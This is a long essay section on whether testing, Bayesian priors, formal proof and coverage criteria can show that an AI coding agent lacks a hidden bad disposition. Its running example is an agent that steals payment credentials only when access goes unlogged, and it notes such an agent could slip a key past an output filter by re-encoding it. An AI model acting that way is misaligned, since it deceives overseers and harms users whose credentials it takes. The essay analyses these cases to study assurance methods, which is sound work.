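### Software that may be perfect

A strong prior can come from the perfection claim described in the first section. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, argue that such a claim can be easier to believe than a tiny failure rate. Someone who claims one failure in a billion hours seems to concede that the program is too complex to be perfect, yet still claims that it almost never fails. The case for perfection can rest on a design so simple that its makers had a real chance of getting it right.

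Two symbols now swap the meanings they had in the first section, to match this literature. From here on, θ is the prior probability that the fault does not exist, and p is the probability of failure on one task if it does. A program with the fault still passes n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which the assessor averages over the values of p that seem possible. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the fault does not exist, after n clean tests, is

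θ / (θ + (1 − θ) · E[(1 − p)^n])

where E stands for that average. For the coding agent, take θ = 0.5. The result depends on how often the assessor expects the agent to fail if it does have the disposition:

| Clean tasks | p = 5 in 10 million | p = 1 in 1,000 | Either, with equal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.501 | over 0.999 | 0.67 |
| 1 million | 0.62 | over 0.999 | 0.77 |
| 6 million | 0.95 | over 0.999 | 0.98 |

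If an assessor uses the true value of p, the company's evaluation of 10,000 tasks raises θ from 0.5 to 0.501. An assessor who expects one failure in 1,000 tasks will wrongly become practically certain from the same evaluation that the agent is harmless.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn about this trap. If the assessor assumes that a faulty program would fail often, a few clean runs seem to prove that the program has no fault, even though the assumption looked pessimistic before the test. Their method asks the assessor only for θ and then uses the value of p that gives the worst prediction. With θ = 0.5, the worst-case chance that the program runs without failure for another period of the same length as the clean record is above 80%, compared with 50% from the flat prior. With θ = 0.9, it is above 95%.

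The gain shrinks as the period ahead gets longer, and the worst-case chance of a clean period falls toward θ. With θ = 0.5 and 10,000 clean tasks completed, the coding agent's worst-case chance of a clean month is almost exactly 50%. The method keeps an assessor from inferring too much from the test, but it doesn't correct a θ that was set too high.

### The RAND question with a prior

According to *Driving to Safety*, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below the human one. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) asked how this figure changes if the developer has reason for confidence before the cars go onto public roads. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a few beliefs they can defend, then uses the prior distribution consistent with those beliefs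 that gives the least favourable answer.

In their main example the developer aims for a death rate ε that is 100 times lower than the human rate H, and θ is the prior probability that the cars have reached this goal. The least favourable prior then has only two possibilities. The cars are exactly at the goal, with probability θ, or they are just worse than human drivers. Every clean mile shifts the odds a little towards the goal, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Solving for the number of miles gives

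n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (H − ε)

With θ = 0.1 this comes to 476 million miles. With θ = 0.5 it comes to 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and with θ = 0.9 it comes to 69 million, a quarter of it. By the same formula, an assessor who starts with θ = 0.95 needs no miles. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on the assessor's choice of θ.

Once the record includes a death, the conservative method can require more miles than a uniform prior. To show a death rate 62% below the human one after one death, a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.9 billion, even with θ = 0.9. The least favourable prior now puts the developer's 90% on a death rate of one in 10^15 miles, the lowest that Zhao and colleagues consider possible. A single death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it counts heavily against the cars. On the same assumptions,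 a fleet with two deaths, the number in Waymo's record to the end of June, would need about 3 billion miles to show that it is safer than human drivers, compared with 578 million under the classical calculation. Much of that increase comes from the assumed minimum of one death in 10^15 miles, which hardly anyone would defend as realistic for a car.

Confidence in an old version only partly carries over to a new one. If a version with θ = 0.9 has driven 69 million clean miles and the developer is 99% sure that its successor is no worse, the successor needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If the developer is only 80% sure, the successor needs 170 million, more than a fresh assessment with θ = 0.9 would require. A company that retrains a coding agent every few months would have to ask how sure it can be that each round of retraining made nothing worse.

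### Where a high θ could come from

For a language model, θ can hardly be the probability of perfection in the strict sense, because a model that samples its output usually gives at least a small probability to almost any action it could take. The version for cars fits better, where θ is the probability that the failure rate is below a negligible level. It also helps to ask about one disposition at a time, because a large model might have no tendency to take payment credentials, even though it is not credible that it has no bad dispositions at all.

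Strigini and Povyakalo describe two kinds of argument for a high θ. A developer can point to earlier products of the same process that have proved free of faults. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) discusses the use of such operating experience. Alternatively, the developer can estimate how many faults the product had before review and what share of them review catches. If it probably had about two faults and review catches 95% of them, 0.1 faults remain on average. If faults arise independently, the chance that none remains is about 90%.

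Both arguments are shaky even for ordinary software. We know only that the earlier products ran for a long time without visible trouble, and they may still have had faults. Statistics on them are scarce, and Littlewood adds that such statistics would describe an average, from which the next product may differ. Expert judgement doesn't make up for this lack of evidence, because assessors of critical software almost never learn whether their estimates were right. Weather forecasters and bookmakers estimate probabilities well because they find out within a day or so.

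The company behind the coding agent has three possible sources of evidence. It could search the training data for examples of credential theft and remove them. That would help somewhat, but the theft consists of ordinary steps, such as opening a file and using a key, that the agent has to learn for its work. The company could also rely on the training method, which rewards the agent for staying within its task. But a million training tasks drawn from real use would contain only one unlogged credential on average, which is the same problem that defeated the evaluation. Training has therefore hardly covered that situation, and what the agent does in it depends on how it generalises from other tasks.

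Inspecting the model's internals is the most direct of the three, since it doesn't require the trigger condition to arise. Its value depends on how often inspectors find such a disposition when there is one. The company could measure this by training known dispositions into copies of the model and asking inspectors to look for them. But planted dispositions may be easier to find than those that training produced by accident, so the measured rate could be too high.

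All of this is weaker than the evidence from a well-run software project, where a reviewer can trace each requirement through the design to the code and check what any line is for. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody can check the design of a system that relies on machine learning this way, because nobody derived the design from the requirements. The company's earlier agents are also little help as a precedent, because their access logs would look clean whether or not they took unlogged credentials.

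Even weak evidence can change θ much more than a short clean test does. A clean evaluation of 10,000 tasks multiplies the odds that the agent is harmless by 1.005. Suppose an inspection is a poor instrument, only twice as likely to come out clean for a harmless agent as for one with the disposition. A clean result still doubles the odds, taking θ from 0.5 to 0.67. It would take about 1.4 million clean tasks to do the same.

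At 0.67, though, there is still a one in three chance that the agent takes 50 credentials a month. The company would need five such doublings to get past 95%, and the doublings multiply only if the inspections miss different things. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still failed on the same inputs, so two inspection methods that both tend to miss rare triggers may provide little more evidence than one.

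A high θ is easier to justify for something simpler than the model. Zhao and colleagues expect much of the prior confidence in a car to come from safety monitors that use no machine learning and only have to bring the car to a safe stop. Littlewood calculates the failure rate of a complex system with a simple backup. If the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the pair fails at most once in a million demands on average. The calculation assumes that an imperfect backup always fails when the main system does, and that the backup's imperfection is independent of the main system's failures. This independence is much easier to defend than independence between the failures of two programs.

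The coding agent's company could write a small program that holds all payment credentials and releases one only when the task calls for it. If the company can justify 99% confidence in this program, perhaps with the help of a formal proof, the average theft rate falls from 5 in 10 million tasks to 5 in a billion. This average combines a 99% chance of no thefts with a 1% chance of up to 50 a month, so the survival claim holds with 99% probability for any length of service. That is true only if the program holds every credential, and the agent may steal a key that somebody left in a file and forgot to register.

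## Dijkstra's maxim and the cases in which absence can be proved

People usually quote Dijkstra's maxim about testing and bugs without the argument that led to it. The argument, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), concerns a computer his university had installed, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Dijkstra asked how anyone could know that the circuit was correct. There are 2^54 such multiplications, or about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years.

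Dijkstra argued that the circuit must get all of these multiplications right, even though the machine would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. A programmer who writes "the product of a and b" relies on the circuit for whatever values a and b turn out to have. Dijkstra was therefore asking for what the first section called a perfection claim. Sampling cannot support such a claim, because it may leave whole classes of critical multiplications untested.

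This holds as long as the tester treats the circuit as a black box. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope was to look inside and argue from the circuit's structure. For example, if the circuit works like long multiplication, someone who shows that it adds and lines up the rows correctly has shown that it works for every pair of numbers, without multiplying any of them. In a lecture from the same period, *On the reliability of programs*, he described the aim as convincing oneself that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. He saw no reason why careful structuring should not eventually reduce the number of test cases needed for software to zero.

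His example can now be tested exhaustively. At a billion multiplications a second, one processor would need about seven months to try all 2^54 pairs, and a thousand processors would need about five hours. But today's processors multiply 64-bit numbers, and trying all 2^128 pairs would take about ten trillion years even at a billion billion multiplications a second.

### When a finite test amounts to a proof

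The clearest exception to the maxim is a program with few enough possible inputs to test them all. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the example of a function that only has to work for dates within 10,000 years of today. There are about 7 million such dates, and a laptop can test them all quickly. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this method. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that it reads and writes), there are 10^50 possible instructions of ten tokens, and a coding task may contain many thousands of tokens.

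Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that a much smaller test can also demonstrate correctness if the tester chooses it in the right way. Their theorem concerns the rule for choosing test inputs, which they call a criterion. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates the two properties that the criterion needs:

- It is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict, so that either every one of them passes or every one fails.
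- It is valid if, whenever the program fails on some input, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion fails.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a test set chosen by a reliable and valid criterion has passed, but the program still fails on some input. Because the criterion is valid, some other test set that satisfies it must fail. Because it is also reliable, every such test set must fail, including the one that passed. That is impossible, so the program has no failing input.

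A short program shows how much depends on the two properties. It should return the size of a whole number without its sign:

if x is negative, return −x; otherwise, return x

A natural criterion is to test one negative number and one that is not negative. A tester tries −5 and 7, gets 5 and 7, and concludes that the program is correct. That conclusion rests on what Bougé calls a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that if the program handles one input in a class correctly, it handles the whole class correctly. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, built their approach to testing on dividing the inputs into such classes. Here the hypothesis looks safe, because the program does the same thing to every negative number.

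In many programming languages it is false for exactly one input. A 32-bit whole number can be as low as −2,147,483,648 but only as high as 2,147,483,647. In Java, for instance, changing the sign of the lowest number gives a result too large to store, and the program returns −2,147,483,648 again. The two-number criterion is valid, since the tester could have picked that number, but it is not reliable, since nearly every other choice passes. A million random inputs would have about one chance in 4,300 of including it. Reading the program doesn't help much either, because the code has only two branches and the special case is in neither of them. It comes from the way the machine stores numbers. (With only 4.3 billion possible inputs, though, a fast computer could try them all in under a minute.)

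The tester could instead adopt the rule of always using −5 and 7. That rule is reliable, because only one test set satisfies it, but it is not valid. A fixed benchmark for language models has a similar weakness, since consistent results across runs do not show that the benchmark contains the inputs that matter.

An evaluator might divide the coding agent's tasks into those with a payment credential within reach and those without, and test some of each. If the test environment logs every access, the agent passes in both classes. But the class with credentials isn't uniform, because the agent behaves differently when access wouldn't be logged. An evaluator who didn't already suspect this disposition would have no reason to split the class by whether access is logged. With ordinary software, an engineer can at least read the code and argue that it treats two inputs the same way.

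A test with these properties is therefore part of a proof. Bougé divides the work into showing that the criterion is good enough and running the test cases, and only the running is routine. *Software Testing* (2010), a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, adds that no computable criterion has both properties. This must mean for programs in general, since trying every input of a small program has both. The theorem also assumes that a program's output for each input is either right or wrong. For a model that samples its output, a tester would have to redefine "right" as a failure probability below some limit and run each task many times to check it.

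### Five missing entries in the Pentium

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The chip calculated a quotient one digit at a time, looking up each digit in a table using the leading bits of the divisor and of what remained to be divided. Five entries in the table contained 0 instead of 2. Intel blamed a script that had copied the values incorrectly, and estimated the cost of the error at $475 million.

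Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, explains why careful testing could miss such a fault. Testers often try to test every part of a design that an input can reach. If they wrongly believe that no input can reach five of the table's entries, they won't write tests for those entries. Random inputs do better because they don't depend on beliefs about the design. For random numbers in double precision (the usual format for scientific work), the chip made about one error in 9 billion divisions, or one per 75 minutes of dividing by Pratt's estimate. At that rate, less than four hours of random division would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault, if something had checked the answers.

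Exhaustive testing was possible for the shorter single-precision format. At the same speed, a hundred chips could have tried all 70 trillion pairs of operands in about four days and found the 1,738 that gave a wrong result. There are far too many double-precision pairs to test this way, but Pratt's account of the algorithm shows how to cover them by proof, as Dijkstra advised. The division is correct as long as each table entry keeps the remainder within a certain range, and on his reconstruction the table has 534 cells. An engineer could therefore check 534 cells and give a general argument that the algorithm works whenever the cells are right, instead of testing more than 10^31 pairs of numbers. Pratt wanted a computer to check such arguments. He thought that proofs checked by hand did more harm than good, because they made people confident enough to skip the mechanical check.

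Once the fault was public, people disagreed about how often users would meet it. The answer depends heavily on which numbers they divide:

| Numbers in the division | Chance of an error | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Random patterns of bits | 1 in 9 billion | Intel |
| Results of simple decimal sums, as in spreadsheets | 1 in 100 million | IBM Research |
| Whole numbers below 100, each reduced by a millionth | 1 in 400 | Pratt |

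Intel's figure agreed with more than a trillion test cases, according to Microprocessor Report (1994). But users don't divide random patterns of bits. IBM Research (1994) pointed out that a risky divisor contains a long run of ones in binary, and that ordinary arithmetic produces such runs. The number 3 is harmless if someone types it in, but a computer that calculates 4.1 − 1.1 gets a number very slightly different from 3, which has the dangerous pattern. When IBM added and subtracted random amounts with one or two decimal places, it found between 45 and 356 risky results in every 100,000, compared with an expected one in 13 billion for random bits.

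For a typical spreadsheet user, Intel estimated one error in 27,000 years and IBM estimated one in 24 days. These estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000. Different assumptions about the numbers being divided account for only a factor of 90, the ratio of IBM's error rate per division to Intel's. The remaining factor of 4,200 arises because Intel assumed 1,000 divisions a day, while IBM assumed 4.2 million, or 15 minutes of solid calculation. Neither company was neutral, since the flawed processor was Intel's and IBM made a competing one.

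Experience did not settle the question. Wolfram Research's *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) reports that the company's large set of routine tests for Mathematica, its technical computing program, had never run into the fault naturally. Edelman (1997) thought it might well be infeasible to evaluate the risk to users. A rate claim about the Pentium needed an operational profile, and the experts couldn't agree on one even for spreadsheets. A correct table would have made the dispute unnecessary, because the error rate from this cause would have been zero whatever numbers people divided. The company behind the coding agent is in a similar position. The agent's rate of theft varies a thousandfold between the company's average customer and a payments firm, but a proof that the agent never steals would hold for both.

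### The compiler with a proof

Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, are an unusually good test of whether proof delivers this in practice. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues (2011) used a tool named Csmith to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and translated others into incorrect code without warning.

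One of the compilers tested with Csmith was CompCert. Its developers had used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that the machine code behaves as the source program requires. The proof covered the middle of the compiler, which optimises the code, but not the front end, which reads the source text. Yang and colleagues found wrong-code errors in the front end. They found none in the middle after about six years of processor time, although they had found errors in that part of every other compiler they tested.

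Six years without an error is still only a test result, and CompCert performs fewer optimisations than compilers such as GCC, so errors could occur in fewer places. But a weak test does not explain the lack of errors in the proved part, because the same tool found errors in CompCert's unproved part.

Csmith also exposed a gap in the proof's assumptions. For some programs with very large stack frames, CompCert produced PowerPC instructions containing a number too big for its 16-bit field. The formal description of the processor left out this limit because the developers expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject such numbers. It did, so users got an error message instead of a bad program. The proof was correct for the processor as described, which differed slightly from the real one.

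### What verifiers prove about neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function, so one can prove things about it. A typical verifier takes a network, a bounded region of inputs and a property of the output, and tries to show that the property holds everywhere in the region. The region usually contains far too many inputs to test individually, and often infinitely many in the mathematical model.

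Consider a toy network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two units of the commonest kind, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x − 0.5)
y = a − b

Suppose someone wants to prove that the output y is never negative. The quickest method carries ranges through the network. Since a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, y must lie between −0.5 and 1. This range is too wide to prove the property because it pairs the lowest a with the highest b, and no input produces both. The verifier can then split the region at x = 0.5. In the lower half, b is always zero, so y lies between 0 and 0.5. In the upper half, a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.5, so y lies between 0 and 1. Together, these two ranges prove the property for every x between 0 and 1. The verifier calculates how far the output can vary within each class of inputs, whereas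 the tester of the sign-removing program assumed that a class was uniform.

The number of classes limits this method. Each unit can be on or off, so n units can give up to 2^n combinations, and wide ranges force the verifier to split repeatedly. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 such units. One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Later tools have handled some image classifiers with millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They typically prove that tiny changes to the pixels of one particular picture cannot change its label, which is much weaker than proving that the classifier is right.

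It is not yet possible to prove failures absent in systems that act in the open world. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why attempts to prove a robot or an automated car safe in every possible scenario have not yet succeeded. The computation can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and the methods are conservative, so they often fail to prove properties that are true. As far as they know, nobody can establish that an automated car will never crash in real traffic. They recommend proving instead that the average failure rate over all scenarios is below a chosen threshold. That is a rate claim with stronger mathematics behind it, and it again requires knowing how often each scenario occurs.

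Better knowledge of a network's internals could make proofs shorter, much as the Pentium's table did. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 very small transformers, the same general type of network as language models, that had each learned to output the largest of a few numbers. Trying every input gives the network's exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Gross and colleagues built 102 shorter proof strategies that relied, to varying degrees, on an explanation of how the network finds the largest number. The shorter proofs relied on more of this explanation, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on the accuracy.

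They also ran into a problem that gets worse as networks grow. No explanation accounts for everything a network does, so a proof has to assume that the unexplained part does as much damage as possible. These worst-case assumptions accumulate across the network, and the final bound becomes too loose to be useful. The experiment did show that Dijkstra's approach of using structure instead of test cases can work in a trained network, though the task was one that a programmer could write in one line.

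### Sound bounds for a language model

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) give a more limited kind of proof that works for real language models. They fix one prompt and consider the probability p that the model's answer is harmful, which the first section called an elicitation probability.

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its possible answers therefore form a tree, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Nobody can search the whole tree, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 128 tokens, the length limit in these experiments, it would have 10^640 branches. But if a search finds some harmful branches, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on p, the total probability of a harmful answer.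 This bound holds with certainty instead of at a confidence level.

The search first explores branches that are likely to turn harmful. Nazeri and colleagues collected 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, averaged the model's internal activity over each group, and took the difference as a direction of "harmfulness". The search favours partial answers that are probable and whose activity lies along that direction. If the direction is misleading, the search will find fewer harmful branches, but the bound will still be correct because the method adds up the probabilities of only the branches it has found.

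They report results for Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, over several sampling settings. They compare their bound with the ordinary statistical one from the same amount of computation, 1,000 generated tokens:

| Request and model | Highest proved lower bound on p | Upper bound from sampling (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for authorised use; Phi-4 | 3 in 100 trillion | 25–28% |
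| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb; Llama | 6 in 10 million | 4–5% |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi; Llama | 4 in 100 million | about 9% |
| Ways to rob a bank; Llama | 1.3 in a million | 9–12% |

Ordinary sampling found no harmful answer in any of these experiments, so its lower bound on p was always zero. The search did find some, which is impressive for so little computation. But even in the best case, p could be anywhere between the search's lower bound and an upper bound about 75,000 times larger.

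A claim of absence depends on the upper bound, which the method does not improve. A proved lower bound is a more exact way of showing that a fault is present. The upper bounds in the table are loose mainly because 1,000 tokens don't allow for many answers. With no failures, about 12 answers give a limit of 26%, and about 95 give a limit of 4%. A million harmless answers would lower the limit to roughly 4 in a million, but the tester would then be relying on the same arithmetic as the argument from failure-free miles.

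In principle, the tree could also give an upper bound on p. If the complete harmless answers found account for 99.9% of the probability, then p is at most 0.1%. This might work for a model that nearly always gives the same short refusal, but it quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. If each token of a 128-token answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 700,000, so the search would have to collect an enormous number of answers.

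The fixed prompt is a more serious limitation for the coding agent, because the hard part is finding a task with an unlogged credential, and a bound for one prompt doesn't help with that. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend their approach from single prompts to distributions of prompts.

### Nobody has specified a misaligned action

All these proofs start from a precise statement of what should be true. For the Pentium, the statement was that the quotient is correct to the last digit, and for CompCert, that the machine code does what the source program requires. For a robot, He and colleagues can define an unsafe scenario as one with a collision, a fall or too much force on contact.

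Nobody has a comparable definition of a misaligned action. People who want to show that an AI model lacks a bad disposition usually have in mind something like "it never acts against the intentions of the people it works for". A verifier would need a formula that decides whether the agent has done so, for any sequence of commands in any circumstances. Such a formula is hard to write even for payment credentials. If a user asks the agent to move a shop to a new card processor, opening the key is part of the job, but if a user asks it to fix a spelling mistake on the checkout page, opening the same key with the same command is theft. The difference is in what the user wanted, which is only partly in the text of the task.

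A collection of examples can't replace the formula. Meyer argues in *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008) that even a million tests are only instances and miss the generalisation that a specification provides. One could train a second network on examples of misconduct and use its output as the definition, and Nazeri and colleagues allow for such a classifier. Any bound would then apply to the outputs that the classifier labels harmful, including those it labels wrongly. The experiments on explosives used an even cruder definition, which counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three acids. A refusal that named one of them as a warning would also have counted.

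The method also requires that once part of an answer is harmful, nothing added afterwards can make it harmless. This condition fits the disclosure of dangerous instructions, which nobody can take back, but it fits many other kinds of misconduct poorly. An agent may write a false progress report and correct it two lines later, or open a credential by accident and immediately tell the user, and in such cases whether its conduct was acceptable depends on the whole episode.

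Specifications go wrong even for trivial programs. In the newsletter essay, the author wrote a function that returns the item before a given one in a list, fixed a bug in it, and then formally specified the fixed version. The specification was wrong for lists in which an item appears twice, and the author noticed only while checking the essay for errors. The mistake did no harm because the verification tool had refused to approve the program. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the tool then approves a program it should reject.

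The usual reply is that safety doesn't require a definition of misalignment, because many bad actions are easy to specify. A computer can check the rule "the agent's process never opens a file on this list unless the task record contains a permission" using file names and records, without having to assess anyone's intentions. The same goes for "no command deletes a backup" or "nothing leaves the test environment over the network". An engineer can enforce such rules with a small program outside the model, like the one that holds the payment credentials in the previous section, and prove that program correct without analysing the model's billions of parameters.

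This reply is correct but limited, though it covers much of what matters for the coding agent. The proof applies only to the small program and leaves the agent's disposition unchanged. The agent would still take the credential if it could, and it might behave just as badly towards something that no rule mentions. A developer can't learn from the proof whether the model is trustworthy, though that may not matter to one who only wants the payment credentials to be safe.

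Narrow rules also leave gaps like those Csmith found in CompCert. Suppose the company wants to protect credentials that are on no list. Keys from a given card processor often share a recognisable format, so the company could block any outgoing message that contains text in that format, and prove that the filter never lets one through. An agent could still send out a key without breaking the rule by first rewriting it in another encoding. A rule against all network traffic would stop that theft whatever the encoding, and would be easier to prove, but the agent could no longer download the software libraries that much of its ordinary work requires.

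## Coverage criteria, from program branches to neurons and situations

When every test in a suite has passed, developers must decide whether they can stop testing. *Coverage and its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) puts this first in a list of questions that people want answered about their tests. Many developers answer it by measuring coverage, because a test cannot expose a fault in code that it never runs. A coverage criterion specifies which parts of a program, model or input space a test set must exercise, and the test set's coverage is the share of those parts that it does exercise.

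### Statements, branches and conditions

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. It is easy to measure and also easy to satisfy, as a two-line program shows:

if the customer is a member, set the rate to 0.9
charge the price times the rate

One test with a member runs both lines, so statement coverage is 100%. But the program fails for everyone else, because it never sets their rate. Branch coverage, also known as decision coverage, counts the outcomes of each decision. Full branch coverage requires a second test with a non-member, and that test exposes the fault.

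Many decisions combine several conditions. Suppose that an aircraft's software may switch on reverse thrust only if the pilot selects it (A) and the wheels either carry weight (B) or are spinning (C). The decision is

A and (B or C)

Two tests are enough for branch coverage, for example one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. Both would pass even if a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or". Testing every combination would take eight tests here and 2^n for n conditions, which quickly becomes too many.

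Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a compromise. For each condition, the tests must show that it can change the outcome by itself while the other conditions stay the same. Four tests do this for the reverse thrust:

| Test | A | B | C | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | on |
| FTF | false | true | false | off |
| TFF | true | false | false | off |
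| TFT | true | false | true | on |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and have different outcomes, so they isolate A. In the same way, TTF and TFF isolate B, and TFF and TFT isolate C. The typing error would show up in both TTF and TFT, where the faulty program would block reverse thrust. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, and that number is often enough, so ten conditions may take 11 tests instead of 1,024.

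DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, requires full MC/DC for the most critical software. Developers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests did not exercise. For each gap, they must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

Full coverage guarantees that the tests have exercised every part on the list, but those parts can still be faulty. The sign-removing program in the previous section reaches full branch coverage with −5 and 7, and still fails on −2,147,483,648. Code coverage also can't reveal missing code. Suppose the programmer forgot about spinning wheels and wrote only "A and B". Three tests now give full MC/DC, and all three pass if the tester leaves C false in each. The list of things to cover comes from the faulty program, so it omits the missing condition. Only a test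 written from the requirement about spinning wheels would find the fault.

### Does coverage predict fault detection?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested how well coverage predicts the number of faults a test suite detects. They drew 31,000 random suites, each of 3 to 3,000 tests, from the developers' own tests for five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. To create faults, they used a tool that makes small changes to a program, such as reversing a condition. Each changed version is called a mutant, and they measured a suite's effectiveness by the share of mutants it detected.

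Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the relationship with a rank correlation, which is 1 if suites with higher coverage always detect more mutants and 0 if there is no relationship. Across suites of all sizes, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites cover more code and detect more mutants, so size alone could produce this result. When they compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and the criterion.

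The suites ranked in almost the same order under statement coverage, decision coverage and a stricter criterion similar to MC/DC. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but is a poor target, and that the aviation rule may add expense without necessarily improving quality.

Inozemtseva and Holmes's evidence does not extend to aviation, because their experiment included nothing close to the full coverage that aircraft software needs. On the strictest criterion, the developers' complete test suites for the five programs reached only 9% to 70% coverage, and a random part of a suite can't cover more than the whole. They also mention earlier studies in which coverage began to matter only at very high levels.

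At the same conference, Rahul Gopinath and colleagues reported nearly the opposite from 250 Java projects. Statement coverage correlated strongly with mutant detection across projects, and adding test suite size did not improve the prediction. Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes both co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which tried to resolve the contradiction.

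Chen and colleagues object to fixing the number of tests. Developers write tests to exercise some behaviour, and that determines how many they write. Coverage and the number of tests therefore rise together, and holding one constant necessarily weakens the apparent effect of the other. Chen and colleagues compare this to having two identical variables, where fixing one leaves no variation in the other to study.

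Some later studies used the same design with single real faults, which creates a further problem. In one case, 23 of 6,068 tests detected the fault. A random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of those 23, so nearly all suites of that size detect the fault whatever their coverage. With so few suites failing, the usual correlation could not exceed 0.56 even for a perfect predictor. This problem is less serious for the 2014 experiment, which measured what share of many mutants each suite detected.

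Chen and colleagues then ran a fairer comparison on 231 real faults. For each fault, they built 100 test sets by picking tests at random and keeping only those that raised coverage, until they reached full coverage. At every size, the resulting sets were more likely on average to detect the fault than random sets of the same size. But when they reduced a set that detected a fault while preserving full coverage, the smaller set often missed the fault.

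Coverage is therefore a reasonable guide to which test to add next, but a weak reason to stop testing, because two test sets can both have full coverage even when only one of them finds the fault.

### From branches to neurons

The program that runs a language model has few branches that depend on the meaning of the text. It multiplies the input by one large table of numbers after another, whatever the user asks for. In a dense network, nearly every weight (a number set by training) helps calculate every output. The first test task therefore runs almost all the code and uses almost all the weights. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, but a varied test set soon uses the rest. The coding agent runs the same code when it corrects a spelling mistake and when it takes a credential, so statement coverage is the same for both.

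In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a replacement in *DeepXplore*, a system for testing image classifiers and other networks. They counted neurons, the network's basic units, instead of statements. A test set covers a neuron if at least one of its inputs pushes the neuron's output above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = neurons with output above t for at least one test / all neurons

The toy network from the previous section has units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5). With t = 0, the input x = 0.7 activates both units, so a single test is enough for 100% neuron coverage. But that test doesn't cover any input below 0.5, where b is off and the network behaves differently.

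Researchers responded with more demanding criteria. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, review about a dozen, of which these are typical:

- K-multisection coverage divides the range of outputs that each neuron had in training into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. With k = 2, x = 0.7 reaches only two of the toy network's four sections.
- Boundary coverage counts neurons that the tests push above or below their range in training.
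- Neural coverage, or NLC, measures how much the outputs of neurons in the same layer vary together.
- Causality-aware coverage estimates which connections between neurons have an effect, and counts how many of them the test data reveal.

Other criteria count combinations of neurons within a layer or along paths through several layers. The number of combinations can grow exponentially, which rules these criteria out for large models.

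The evidence that such criteria help testers find failures is weak. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Zenan Li and colleagues, 2019) found little correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in sets of natural images. It argued that earlier successes came from the accompanying search for adversarial inputs, which are altered to make a network fail. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2020) found that generating images to raise neuron coverage produced test sets that revealed fewer defects, looked less natural, and led to a less even spread of predictions.

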